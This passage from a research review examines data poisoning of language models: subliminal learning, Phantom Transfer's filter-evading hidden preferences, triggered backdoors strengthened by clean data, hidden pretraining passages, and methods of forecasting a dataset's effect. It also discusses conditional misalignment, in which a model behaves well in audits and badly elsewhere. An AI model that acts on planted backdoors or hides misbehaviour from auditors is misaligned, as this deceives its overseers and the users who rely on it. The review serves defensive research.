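The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires them, at a minimum, to name their large public datasets and their crawlers, give the period of collection, and list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content. Smaller companies must list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

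The European Commission designed the summary mainly for copyright holders and others with legal rights in the data, and it would rarely help anyone find poisoned documents. The Commission does not ask for individual documents, and a site with a few hundred poisoned pages is unlikely to be among the largest 10% of domains. The domain list also leaves out public datasets compiled by others, so a provider that took all its web text from Common Crawl could name the snapshots it used and list no domains. Disclosure may even help attackers a little, since Graf and colleagues point out that knowing a developer's sources makes it easier to choose where to plant text.

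### A propaganda network with known addresses

Provenance ought to work best against a source that everyone can identify. The Pravda network, about 150 websites run from Moscow, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Almost all of its content is copied from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and government agencies. Few people read it. The technology site The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the sites. The low readership supports a warning by the American Sunlight Project, reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, a tactic researchers call "LLM grooming".

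The evidence that grooming works is mixed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread, and they repeated its claims about a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little sign of grooming. They gave 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked narratives to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025). In a test for the same article, ChatGPT and Copilot both called two of NewsGuard's stories false.

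The two studies used different questions and chatbots, which could account for much of the gap. NewsGuard chose stories that the network had published, and few other pages may cover some of them. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they saw to such "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have written little.

Neither study shows that the network has affected any model's training. Many chatbots search the web while answering, so a chatbot that cites a Pravda page may have found it through search rather than learned it in training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard as referring to the chatbots' "retrieved data". The Alliance for Securing Democracy states that the articles end up in training data, but NewsGuard's test cannot establish that. A better test would be to question models with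 web search turned off and look for the network's domains in an open corpus.

The network is large enough that it could plausibly affect training. If its 3.6 million articles averaged 500 tokens, they would total 1.8 billion tokens, or about 0.01% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. When Graf and colleagues planted brand comparisons at that rate, their 1.3-billion-parameter model's preferences shifted by 18.7 percentage points before fine-tuning, but only 3.3 points afterwards. The network's effect on any one belief would probably be smaller, because its articles cover many stories and deduplication would remove many of the copies.

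A developer can block 150 known domains in minutes, but the claims would still be on the state media sites they came from and on any site that had repeated them. An analysis on Lawfare describes how false stories saturate fringe outlets and then spread into the wider web, where AI systems pick them up. The consensus rule in the official guidance would fail here because 150 seemingly independent websites agree. Counting owners instead of websites would fix this, but only if someone has identified the owners.

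Developers who block unreliable sources also need better ones to replace them, but many publishers now keep AI companies out. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite a finding that over 28% of the most actively maintained, critical sources in the C4 corpus barred AI crawlers completely between 2023 and 2024. If reliable news sites withdraw while propaganda sites allow every crawler, the data voids in training corpora will probably grow.

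### Insiders and synthetic text

All the remedies that Carlini and colleagues propose depend on the honesty of the people who maintain, collect and download a dataset. If an employee adds poisoned documents before anyone computes the hashes, they will be certified along with everything else. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of every address, caption and hash, similar to the logs that help expose fraudulent website certificates. This would reveal a maintainer who gave one customer a different version of the data, but not one who gave everybody the same poisoned version. The signed database that the NSA and its partners recommend would show which employee made a change, but someone would first have to suspect the change was malicious.

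The record for synthetic data can be complete and still omit the original source of harmful content. If a developer trains a model on text that another model wrote, the record will correctly list that other model and the date. But if someone poisoned the other model's training data, the harmful content comes from documents that the developer has probably never seen. The same problem arises when a language model rewrites web pages, because it can add claims that the original pages did not contain.

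The agencies advise developers to ask model suppliers to certify that their training data contained no *known* compromised data, which would not cover poison that nobody has found. The European Commission's template requires providers to name any publicly available model that generated their synthetic data and to link to its summary. Providers need only give a general description of a generator that is not on the market. An outsider could follow these links from one model to the next, but would find only a list of datasets and large domains at the end.

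## Can poison be hidden so that no reading of the documents reveals it?

A language model that trains on another model's writing can pick up that model's preferences, even if the writing never mentions them. Researchers have turned this effect into a poisoning attack, and have also found harmless-looking documents that change a model for other reasons. Almost all the evidence comes from fine-tuning. The one pretraining experiment used text that an off-the-shelf quality filter would have removed.

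### A love of cats in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue thousands of lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers. The researchers then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats, and ask it for its favourite animal.

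Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained a student on 25,800 such lists. The student then named the cat 87% of the time, although a person reading every list would have seen only numbers.

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed only when teacher and student started from the same trained parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same for the OLMo and Qwen model families. A Qwen model named dogs in 10.1% of its answers before training on numbers from a dog-loving OLMo model, and in 5.2% afterward. According to *Beyond Owls* (2026), subliminal learning can pass on skills and backdoors as well as preferences. A student became better at counting letters by training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but a student that started from different parameters than the teacher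 did not improve.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer between different base models, using models of up to about a billion parameters, but it was much weaker than transfer within the same base model. When teacher and student started as the same Pythia model, 97% of students became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any student in a control group, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, only 14% of students did, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

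Subliminal learning through numbers is a small threat to pretraining because a new model starts from random parameters that someone planting text on the web cannot know. The threat is greater for a developer who fine-tunes a model on text written by another model built from the same base model.

Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student named the wolf in 50% of answers when these matched the training instructions, but in only 13% when the researchers removed them. Feng and colleagues also saw almost no effect from full fine-tuning on 25,800 lists, but a strong one on 500,000. So the same data can be harmless in one training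 run and effective in another, and a developer can't tell which will happen by reading it.

### Eleven defences against Phantom Transfer

The lists of numbers would look out of place in most training data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues adapted the method to ordinary questions and answers, and their version works across different base models. They had a teacher model briefly answer the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a public fine-tuning dataset, while favouring one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer that a keyword search or a language-model judge flagged as related to the target. One surviving answer defines an API as "A software intermediary."

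They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 on the results and asked each model 50 variants of a question such as "Name your favourite country". The attack success rate, the share of answers that named the target, was near zero for models trained on clean answers.

Draganov and colleagues first checked that their filters could catch older attacks. A word-frequency filter and a language-model judge both flagged every example containing an odd trigger word. A judge given a description of the attack also caught every example in four subtler datasets, two of which hid a code in harmless multiple-choice answers. But the word-frequency filter missed all of one dataset of answers about Israeli dishes.

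Neither filter flagged more than 5.8% of Phantom Transfer's poisoned examples, even when the judge was given the target, the method and examples of suspicious answers. The basic versions of these filters wrongly flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset, so filtering did about as well as deleting examples at random.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named Catholicism after each of the 11 defences. One is a control that deletes a random tenth of the data, so its result is close to the success rate with no defence.

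| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Delete 10% of examples at random (control) | 66% |
| Word frequencies, compared with ordinary Alpaca answers | 72% |
| Word frequencies, compared with a clean version of the same dataset | 68% |
| Judge that does not know the attack | 74% |
| Judge that knows the target and the method | 46% |
| Paraphrase every answer with another model | 32% |
| Activation clustering | 56% |
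| Spectral signatures | 72% |
| SPECTRE | 56% |
| Isolation forest (another outlier detector) | 50% |
| Classifier trained on examples of the poison | 34% |

With only 50 questions, each figure could easily be off by seven points. Paraphrasing and the trained classifier clearly helped, and the informed judge probably did, but none of them stopped the attack.

The defenses also did not help consistently. Paraphrasing cut the success rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%, a large reduction, although Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. After paraphrasing, the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. The trained classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin but left the preference for Reagan at 56%. A real defender would not have that classifier, because training it requires samples of the poison for the right targets.

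Some of these defences might work better in practice than they did in this setup. Every example in the dataset was poisoned, so activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE had no clean majority to compare the poison with. The informed judge was also at a disadvantage because it was GPT-5.1 mini, the same model that Draganov and colleagues had used to screen the answers while making the dataset, and it had already passed these answers three times. A stronger or just different judge might have caught more.

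### Faint traces in the text

Some readers found signs of the poison. Commenters noticed that the pro-Stalin answers kept returning to "forging ahead" and crushing dissent, as Draganov and colleagues discuss in a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*. In their first post about the attack, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, they concede that a reader who knows what to look for can find subtle references to the target. Feng and colleagues, citing later investigations, report that people and language-model judges can often identify the preference by reading the data.

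The traces can be very slight. One answer that the informed judge removed from the pro-British dataset listed things people forget when planning a party: "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." An American would have written "trash bags", and the paraphrasing model made that change. Deleting every document that mentions bin liners would make no sense, but a dataset with thousands of such word choices might well look British.

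Draganov and colleagues reply that the obvious traces can't fully explain the attack, because it still worked after the informed judge had removed everything it linked to the target. They suspect that all language models learn similar associations between ways of writing and subjects during pretraining. This would explain why the preference passes between model families and often survives paraphrasing. It also fits their finding that the effect depends on the type of request. Gemma 3 named Catholicism more than half the time after training on 5,000 answers to very open-ended requests, such as telling a story, but less than 20% of the time after training on as many answers to moderately open-ended requests.

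One of their experiments is hard to reconcile with this. They made another dataset by adjusting the teacher's internal activations to favour the target, instead of instructing the teacher to favour it, and did not filter the answers. Many of the answers openly praised the target, but in most settings the models trained on them named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time. Nobody has identified which features of the text carry the preference.

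Draganov and colleagues showed that removing suspicious answers individually leaves enough of the preference in the rest to influence a model trained on them. This doesn't prove that reading can't reveal the poison, because their judge considered one answer at a time and they did not formally test human reviewers.

### Why this attack needs so much poison

Phantom Transfer is a poor way to attack pretraining because the poison must make up a large share of the data. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000, which is the same 40% share. They add in a follow-up post that a half-and-half mixture of open-ended poisoned examples and clean ones "doesn't do anything".

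Souly and colleagues found the opposite for their gibberish backdoor, which needed about 250 documents regardless of how much clean text surrounded them. A commenter on the follow-up post suggests a plausible reason. The backdoor depends on a rare trigger that clean documents don't contain, so training on them doesn't weaken it. A general fondness for Catholicism has no trigger, so training on each clean answer moves the model back towards its normal preferences.

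If the attack depends on the poison's share of the corpus, someone posting on the web could not supply enough text. Even 1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus is 150 billion tokens, more than 80 times the estimated output of the Pravda network. An attacker with far less text would do better to state the preference openly, as Graf and colleagues did with their brand comparisons.

If a developer uses one model to write or rewrite a whole dataset, a hidden preference in that model could affect every document. No one has tested whether such a preference would survive in pretraining, where the rewritten text would be mixed with other sources. Larger models may be more susceptible. When Draganov and colleagues made datasets favouring 30 public figures, the attack worked for more of the figures on a 27-billion-parameter model than on models with 12 billion or 4 billion parameters.

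They also made a version with a trigger, in which a mention of Reagan led the model to favour Catholicism. It worked on all four models and resisted both the informed judge and paraphrasing. The reverse, with Catholicism as the trigger for Reagan, worked much less well. If the commenter is right, a triggered preference should depend less on the share of poison. But Draganov and colleagues tested the triggered version only on a dataset that was half poisoned, so it is unknown whether a few hundred examples would be enough.

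### When clean data makes the poison work

Clean data can also strengthen an attack. *Homeopathic Learning*, the fine-tuning study in which a model learned to answer a user named Michael in German, combines subliminal learning with a trigger. A teacher model told to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for Michael. The same model, without that instruction, wrote lists for other users. None of the lists contained any German.

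A student trained only on Michael's 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, it gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that mentioned other names. Longer training on the 5,000 lists did not produce the backdoor, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone produced German in at most 4% of answers. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest, at 58.7%, when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and it disappeared when all of them were poisoned.

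The effect can also occur without hidden signals from a teacher. In another experiment, the poison was 600 answers that gave Michael American bird names obsolete since the nineteenth century. Adding 20,000 answers that gave other users current bird names raised the rate at which an 8-billion-parameter model adopted a nineteenth-century persona with Michael from 8.1% to 71.9% of its answers. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers found it to be lenient.

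The proposed explanation is that the clean examples lead the model to associate the behaviour with the name Michael instead of the task of continuing a list. The name and the task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so either could explain why the answers differ slightly from normal. Without clean examples, the model associates the difference with the task, because this requires a smaller change to the model and training favours small changes. The behaviour then never appears in ordinary conversation, which does not involve lists of numbers. The clean lists contain the same task without the difference, so the only remaining explanation is the name, which can appear in any conversation.

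The researchers express this as a ridge regression, a statistical model that fits data while penalising large coefficients. It predicts the fraction L of the teacher's behaviour that a student will show when a chat prompt contains the trigger:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constants a and c express how strongly the penalty discourages the model from associating the behaviour with the task and with the trigger respectively. Because a name is a small part of a prompt, c is much larger than a. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c:

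- 5,000 poisoned examples alone: L = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 3%
- The same with 100,000 clean examples of the same task: L = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 76%
- The same with 100,000 unrelated clean examples: L ≈ 3%

They chose these constants to illustrate the pattern, so the closeness of 76% to the 72% they measured means little. But the formula correctly implies that unrelated data should not help. When the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instructions from Alpaca, the German answers disappeared. Replacing only half of them weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. The formula does not explain why a different model, Gemma 3, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones.

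These results are a problem for screening documents one at a time, because whether a document is harmful can depend on the rest of the corpus. They also cast doubt on testing a suspicious batch by training a small model on it. A developer who did that with Michael's 5,000 lists would have seen no German, and might then have mixed the lists with the clean data that made them effective.

It is unclear whether this could happen in pretraining. The language-model experiments used two small models, trained mostly with LoRA. A web corpus contains text similar to almost anything an attacker might write, so the necessary clean examples would probably be there already. But adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again once the average training batch contained less than one poisoned example. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered among 260 million, a batch of a few thousand would almost never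 contain one.

### A behaviour that appears nowhere in the corpus

In the gibberish experiment, the poisoned documents contained both the trigger and an example of the behaviour, so someone who knew either could search for it. *Winter Soldier* describes a pretraining attack that such a search would miss. The researchers, most of them at Meta, wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained a model on their data. They paired secret prompts with secret responses, all made of random tokens, and instead of putting those pairs in the corpus, they added passages that change a model's parameters in roughly the same direction as training on the pairs would.

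They pretrained models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 5 to 10 billion tokens. The added passages made up less than 0.005% of the text. When they gave the largest model the secret prompts, it ranked the tokens of the secret responses among its most likely predictions so often that the probability of this happening by chance was about 1 in 10^55. The effect was stronger in larger models, and benchmark scores did not change significantly.

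The secrets were hidden, but the passages were easy to spot. They were jumbles of names and sentence fragments, and the quality classifier rejected every one. The researchers also believe that a perplexity filter would catch them, but their evidence is weak because they report an average perplexity of 8.6, which is not high, and give no figure for clean text. Deduplication would also have removed some of the poison, since they had inserted some passages more than once.

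The researchers did not try to write fluent passages, so a more careful attacker might get past the classifier. But fluent writing would leave far fewer wordings to choose from, and the attack works only if the wording has a precise effect on the model. The attacker would also need to know the developer's architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The researchers did not test whether the secrets survive post-training, or whether the method can plant anything more complex than a few random tokens.

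### Good advice that has bad effects

A document can cause harm even if nothing is hidden in it. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on advice that was sound in its original setting. One dataset contained 1,000 examples of advice to researchers to keep and share their data so that others could check the results. The team then asked the fine-tuned models about situations where the same advice would be wrong, such as handling the personal data of a mobile app's users.

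A language-model judge rated at most 2.4% of the models' answers to the privacy questions as misaligned before fine-tuning, and between 11.9% and 31.2% afterwards. Training on advice about choosing farm animals by sex had a larger effect on questions about treating men and women equally, where misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1%. Bakman and colleagues call this context confusion. They found that the model's internal representations of the two kinds of question were very similar, so training changed its answers to both.

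A judge had screened the training examples and removed those it considered misaligned, generally fewer than 1%. It correctly passed the rest, which contained nothing objectionable. Broader safety checks would probably have missed the problem too, since scores on three general alignment tests hardly changed. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help. The models returned to their original rates after 50 good answers to privacy questions were added, but a developer would have to know that privacy was the problem to try this.

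Bakman and colleagues had written the test questions to resemble the training examples, which made confusion more likely. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. They also found a milder case in Dolly, an existing public dataset. They selected 391 examples that asked which of several options to choose or avoid, such as which vehicles can't get a flat tyre. Models trained on these gave more unfair answers about groups of job applicants than models trained on 391 random examples from Dolly.

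Nobody had planted these examples, but an attacker could look for data with such effects. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a stress test in which its model Claude, given enough attempts, wrote training data that passed a safety screen but still made a small model misaligned.

### Evidence that adds up across documents

A signal too weak to identify a poisoned document may still identify a poisoned source. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on their own poison to sort answers into five equally common groups, one for clean answers and one for answers favouring each of the four targets. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, which makes it almost useless for judging a single answer.

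But suppose a developer runs the classifier on 1,000 answers from one supplier, and the classifier is equally accurate for every group and spreads its mistakes evenly. It will label about 300 answers pro-Reagan if the supplier's data favours Reagan, and about 175 if the data is clean. Chance would rarely shift either number by more than 30, so the developer could confidently tell a poisoned supplier from a clean one without being able to say which answers revealed the poison.

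The numbers in subliminal learning may work in a similar way. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The random lists passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A reader can't see these frequencies in a single list, but a count over thousands of lists might show that they are unusual.

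To use this, a developer needs something to compare the data with. A developer that knows which model wrote a dataset could give a clean copy of that model the same prompts and compare the two sets of answers as a whole. Draganov and colleagues gave one of their word-frequency filters a clean version of the dataset, but they used the filter to flag individual answers. Comparing whole datasets would also pick up harmless differences, such as those caused by a change in the instructions about length, and the developer would have to work out which differences matter.

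Knowing the source can also help prevent the kind of backdoor that clean data strengthens. *Homeopathic Learning* suggests that, before mixing data from several models, developers remove or standardise templates and tags that reveal which model wrote an example, because such marks could act as triggers. Nobody has tested this yet. Developers could still record the sources in a separate file that the model is not trained on.

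Comparing sources would not reveal context confusion. The advice to share research data is what a clean model would have written too.

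## Can a dataset's effect on a model be predicted before training?

Developers can try to estimate a dataset's effect on a model before training when they can't tell by reading the data. Some methods examine a model's activations as it processes the data, while others use a language model to predict the result of training. Researchers have tested these methods on fine-tuning data, mostly looking for traits such as flattery or malice rather than backdoors.

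### Projecting each example onto a trait

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that represent character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a developer can build one from just a description of the trait. The developer has the model write responses that show the trait and responses that don't, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other.

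To score a training example, the developer records the model's activations a(x, y) on the prompt x and the dataset's answer y. The model then writes its own answer y′ to the same prompt, and the score is the difference along the trait's direction v:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

A high score means that the dataset's answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer would, so training on it should strengthen the trait. A simpler score, v · a(x, y), takes less compute because it leaves out the model's own answer. Both methods score each example separately.

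Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested both scores on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used four datasets in which half the examples were sound and half contained strange opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice or mathematical mistakes. Training on narrow flaws like these can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining worked well for opinions and medical advice, where the flawed answers resembled the "evil" trait being measured. It was much less reliable for mathematical mistakes, which do not resemble that trait even if training on many of them has bad effects. The score that needs less compute sometimes failed completely on the mathematical dataset.

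They also tested real conversations from OpenAssistant, a public dataset in which 2% to 3% of the text is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples ranked safest by the score that takes less compute gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Some of that improvement may come from training on less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of data. The filter also discarded 95% of the examples to avoid a small toxic minority. Discarding that much is practical in fine-tuning, where a few good examples can have a large effect, but not in pretraining.

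### Adding a dataset's average to the model

The lists and short answers used in subliminal learning and Phantom Transfer look harmless one at a time, so Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict the effect of similar datasets as a whole. They run the model on the examples, take its activations at the last token of each, and average them to get a vector h. They then ask the untrained model questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" while adding a multiple of h to its activations a:

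ã = a + α·h

If the model names pandas more often than before, the prediction is that training on the data will have the same effect. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target.

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

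The method predicted the right direction in three cases, which is an achievement because a keyword search and GPT-4o found nothing in any of these datasets. But it badly underestimated the Reagan effect and predicted the wrong direction for New York. Training on ordinary data also cut the New York figure, to 0.8%, so most of that drop came from fine-tuning itself, which the method does not simulate.

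The forecasts would probably be worse in practice. Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a developer would have to choose α before knowing the dataset's actual effect. With four examples from the Reagan dataset, the forecast fell from 17.6% when α was 2 to zero when α was 3, because large values make the model produce nonsense. The method gave no false alarms on ordinary data, but only after the researchers ignored shifts below a threshold they set separately for each model and task. Every example in the biased datasets was biased, and the researchers expect mixed data to be harder.

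### Finding the concepts that a dataset rewards

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe a way to find out what a dataset teaches without choosing a trait first. It works on preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. The main version has four steps:

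1. Run both answers in every pair through the model and record which features are active.
2. Group features that tend to occur together into concepts, and group pairs whose answers involve similar concepts.
3. For each concept m and group of pairs k, measure how much more often the concept appears in preferred answers than in rejected ones. Call this u, and compare its average inside the group with its average outside.
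4. Split the data in half, keep only the differences that have the same sign in both halves, and rank them by size. A language model then describes each group in words.

The quantity in the third step is:

Δ(k, m) = average of u inside group k − average of u outside it

Subtracting the outside average removes differences that run through the whole dataset, such as preferred answers being longer.

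They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, the public post-training data for Olmo 3. Their predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much each concept changed after training (R² = 0.9). They also found pairs that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and safety tests confirmed that the trained model refused fewer of them. A second version, which looks for effects on particular kinds of prompt, was less accurate (R² = 0.58) but found stranger problems, including flattery in answers about speculative physics and invented web links in answers on sensitive subjects.

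Nobody had planted these problems, and the accuracy reports do not include a false alarm rate. Bhalla and colleagues did plant traits, such as constantly bringing up goblins, in 5% of the data, but only to test whether they could suppress a trait they already knew about. It is therefore unknown whether the method would expose poison designed to look harmless.

### Forecasting misbehaviour from the text

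Outsiders can't look inside a model that its maker keeps private. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) have language models read the dataset and predict whether training on it will cause any of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). To test the predictions, they fine-tuned 17 models on various combinations of 32 datasets. They counted misbehaviour as having emerged if a model chose bad answers to 200 multiple-choice questions significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and if the increase was larger than harmless training would explain.

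Ten of the datasets were designed to look harmless. GPT-4o wrote answers with a subtle flaw, such as confident financial predictions with no basis, and GPT-5 removed any that lacked the flaw or that a safety reviewer would flag. Six more datasets contained sound questions and answers. Another 16 were samples of real post-training data, most of which had 10% to 50% bad examples mixed in.

The best forecaster starts with GPT-5, which samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then uses the report and some examples to score how coherently the data push a model towards each kind of misbehaviour. A logistic regression turns four numbers into a probability:

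p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(1.97 − 0.96α − 2.40B + 0.50γ + 0.19b))

Here α is how often this misbehaviour emerged in earlier training runs, γ is Gemini's score for it, B is Gemini's highest score for any misbehaviour, and b is how often the model already misbehaved this way. Each is measured in standard deviations from its average. The forecast is 12% for a dataset that is average on all four, and 48% if B and γ are both one standard deviation higher. γ almost duplicates B, which is why a high γ appears to reduce the risk. Dropping γ does not make the forecasts worse.

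The regression was tested on new datasets and the five strongest models, none of which had been used to fit it. It gave a higher forecast to a case where misbehaviour emerged than to one where it did not 80% of the time. Seventeen leading language models prompted for forecasts scored between 48% and 65% on this measure, and guessing would score 50%. When half the test cases were real problems, the best forecaster classified 69.7% of all cases correctly. Only 22% of cases in the original test set were real problems. At that rate, about six in ten warnings would be false alarms if the forecaster were equally accurate on both kinds of case.

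The forecasts apply to whole datasets, but Chen, Lee and colleagues also used them to help a language-model filter find bad examples. In one test, a quarter of the examples came from a coding assistant that deliberately gave poor help. The filter caught 2% of these without the forecast and 21% with it. Filtering 1,000 real conversations reduced misbehaviour on the multiple-choice test for all four models in the main comparison. But on GPT-4.1, deleting the same number at random worked better, and an audit using long conversations found no clear benefit.

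### Traits that nobody thought to name

Persona vectors require a specified trait, and the method of Wang and colleagues requires questions about the suspected preference. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona directions in a 27-billion-parameter model to compare two kinds of text for training false facts into it. Only the sycophancy direction distinguished the two kinds of text for every fact, and it was hard to interpret. The researchers point out that a fixed list of traits can't flag a problem nobody anticipated, and such problems matter most when screening unfamiliar data.

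The concept method partly answers this objection, because it can turn up flattery about physics without anyone suggesting it first. But someone must still recognise a suspicious concept in a long list, and the published tests mainly use preference pairs. The forecaster also offers a partial answer. B, Gemini's highest score for any misbehaviour, had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of kinds of misbehaviour that emerged after training, so a high B might warn of kinds that are not on the list. Chen, Lee and colleagues suggest testing this by leaving some kinds out when building the forecaster, but have not done so. Even if the warning works, B might not rise for a bias towards one brand of printer, which is not misbehaviour in this sense.

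### Why a backdoor barely moves the average

If a share ε of a dataset is poisoned, its average activation moves by only that share of the difference between poisoned and clean text:

shift = ε × (average of poisoned text − average of clean text)

For 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, ε is about one in a million, so the shift would be far too small to notice, even though 250 documents can plant a backdoor. Forecasting from a sample would also be likely to miss the poisoned documents, because an agent that read 200 random documents from that corpus would have about a 0.02% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

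Small groups are hard for the concept method too. Many of the prompt groups that Bhalla and colleagues found made up only about 0.1% of the data, which they say may be too little to change the model noticeably. Goodfire's summary of their work, *predictive data debugging*, uses the example of a dataset of 260,000 preference pairs, where 0.1% would be 260 pairs. Ignoring a group that small may be reasonable for ordinary examples, but not for a backdoor.

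Scoring each document separately avoids the averaging problem. A document that pairs a trigger with a malicious answer could score high on an "evil" direction however large the corpus is. But a crime novel could also score high, and a document that teaches a model to switch to German probably would not. Developers who have recorded where their data came from could also average the activations for each source. A few hundred poisoned documents from one website would then make up most of that site's average. Both methods still need to be tested on planted backdoors.

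### Trial runs on a smaller model

The most direct way to predict what data will do to a model is to train a smaller model on it first. Chen, Lee and colleagues told three leading language models how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data. This raised the leading models' forecast scores from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, on the scale where guessing scores 0.5. Results from one weaker model provided most of the gain. This is good evidence that small models can help predict how larger ones will behave, although the forecaster that only read the data scored higher, at 0.80.

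A small model is less useful for choosing which examples to delete. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found that the same harmful dataset made every model they tested misaligned. But influence scores, which estimate each example's effect on a model, worked best when they were used to filter data for the same model they were computed with.

The trial must also use a similar training method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment that fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. Fine-tuning with LoRA moved the model towards a misaligned persona, but training all its parameters on the same data did not. A developer who used LoRA to save compute in the trial could get a different result from the full run.

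For backdoors, the size of the trial model may matter less than the number of poisoned documents it sees. The gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues needed about as many documents in their smallest model as in their largest, so the smallest could have stood in for the largest if it had seen the same number. But it trained on less than a twentieth as much text. A random sample of that size from the large model's corpus would contain only about 12 of the 250 poisoned documents, too few for the attack to work. The trial would show no backdoor, but the full run would produce a backdoored model. To avoid this, the developer would have to train the small model on the entire corpus, or on all the text from one suspicious source.

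Even then, auditors have to test the trial model with the right prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies for emergent misalignment can hide it until certain cues appear in the context, so a model may behave well in an audit and badly elsewhere. A trial on a single batch would also miss poison that works only when mixed with clean data, as in *Homeopathic Learning*.

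### Screening trillions of tokens

Kowal and colleagues timed their methods on 1,000 examples. The faster projection took 57 seconds and the more accurate one, which includes the model's own answers, took 142 seconds, compared with nearly 20 minutes for gradient-based influence scores. Running the faster projection on a model a tenth the size of the final one would add about 3% to the compute needed for pretraining. The more accurate projection would need more compute because the model has to generate text as well as process it. It would also need adapting, because web pages are not divided into prompts and answers.

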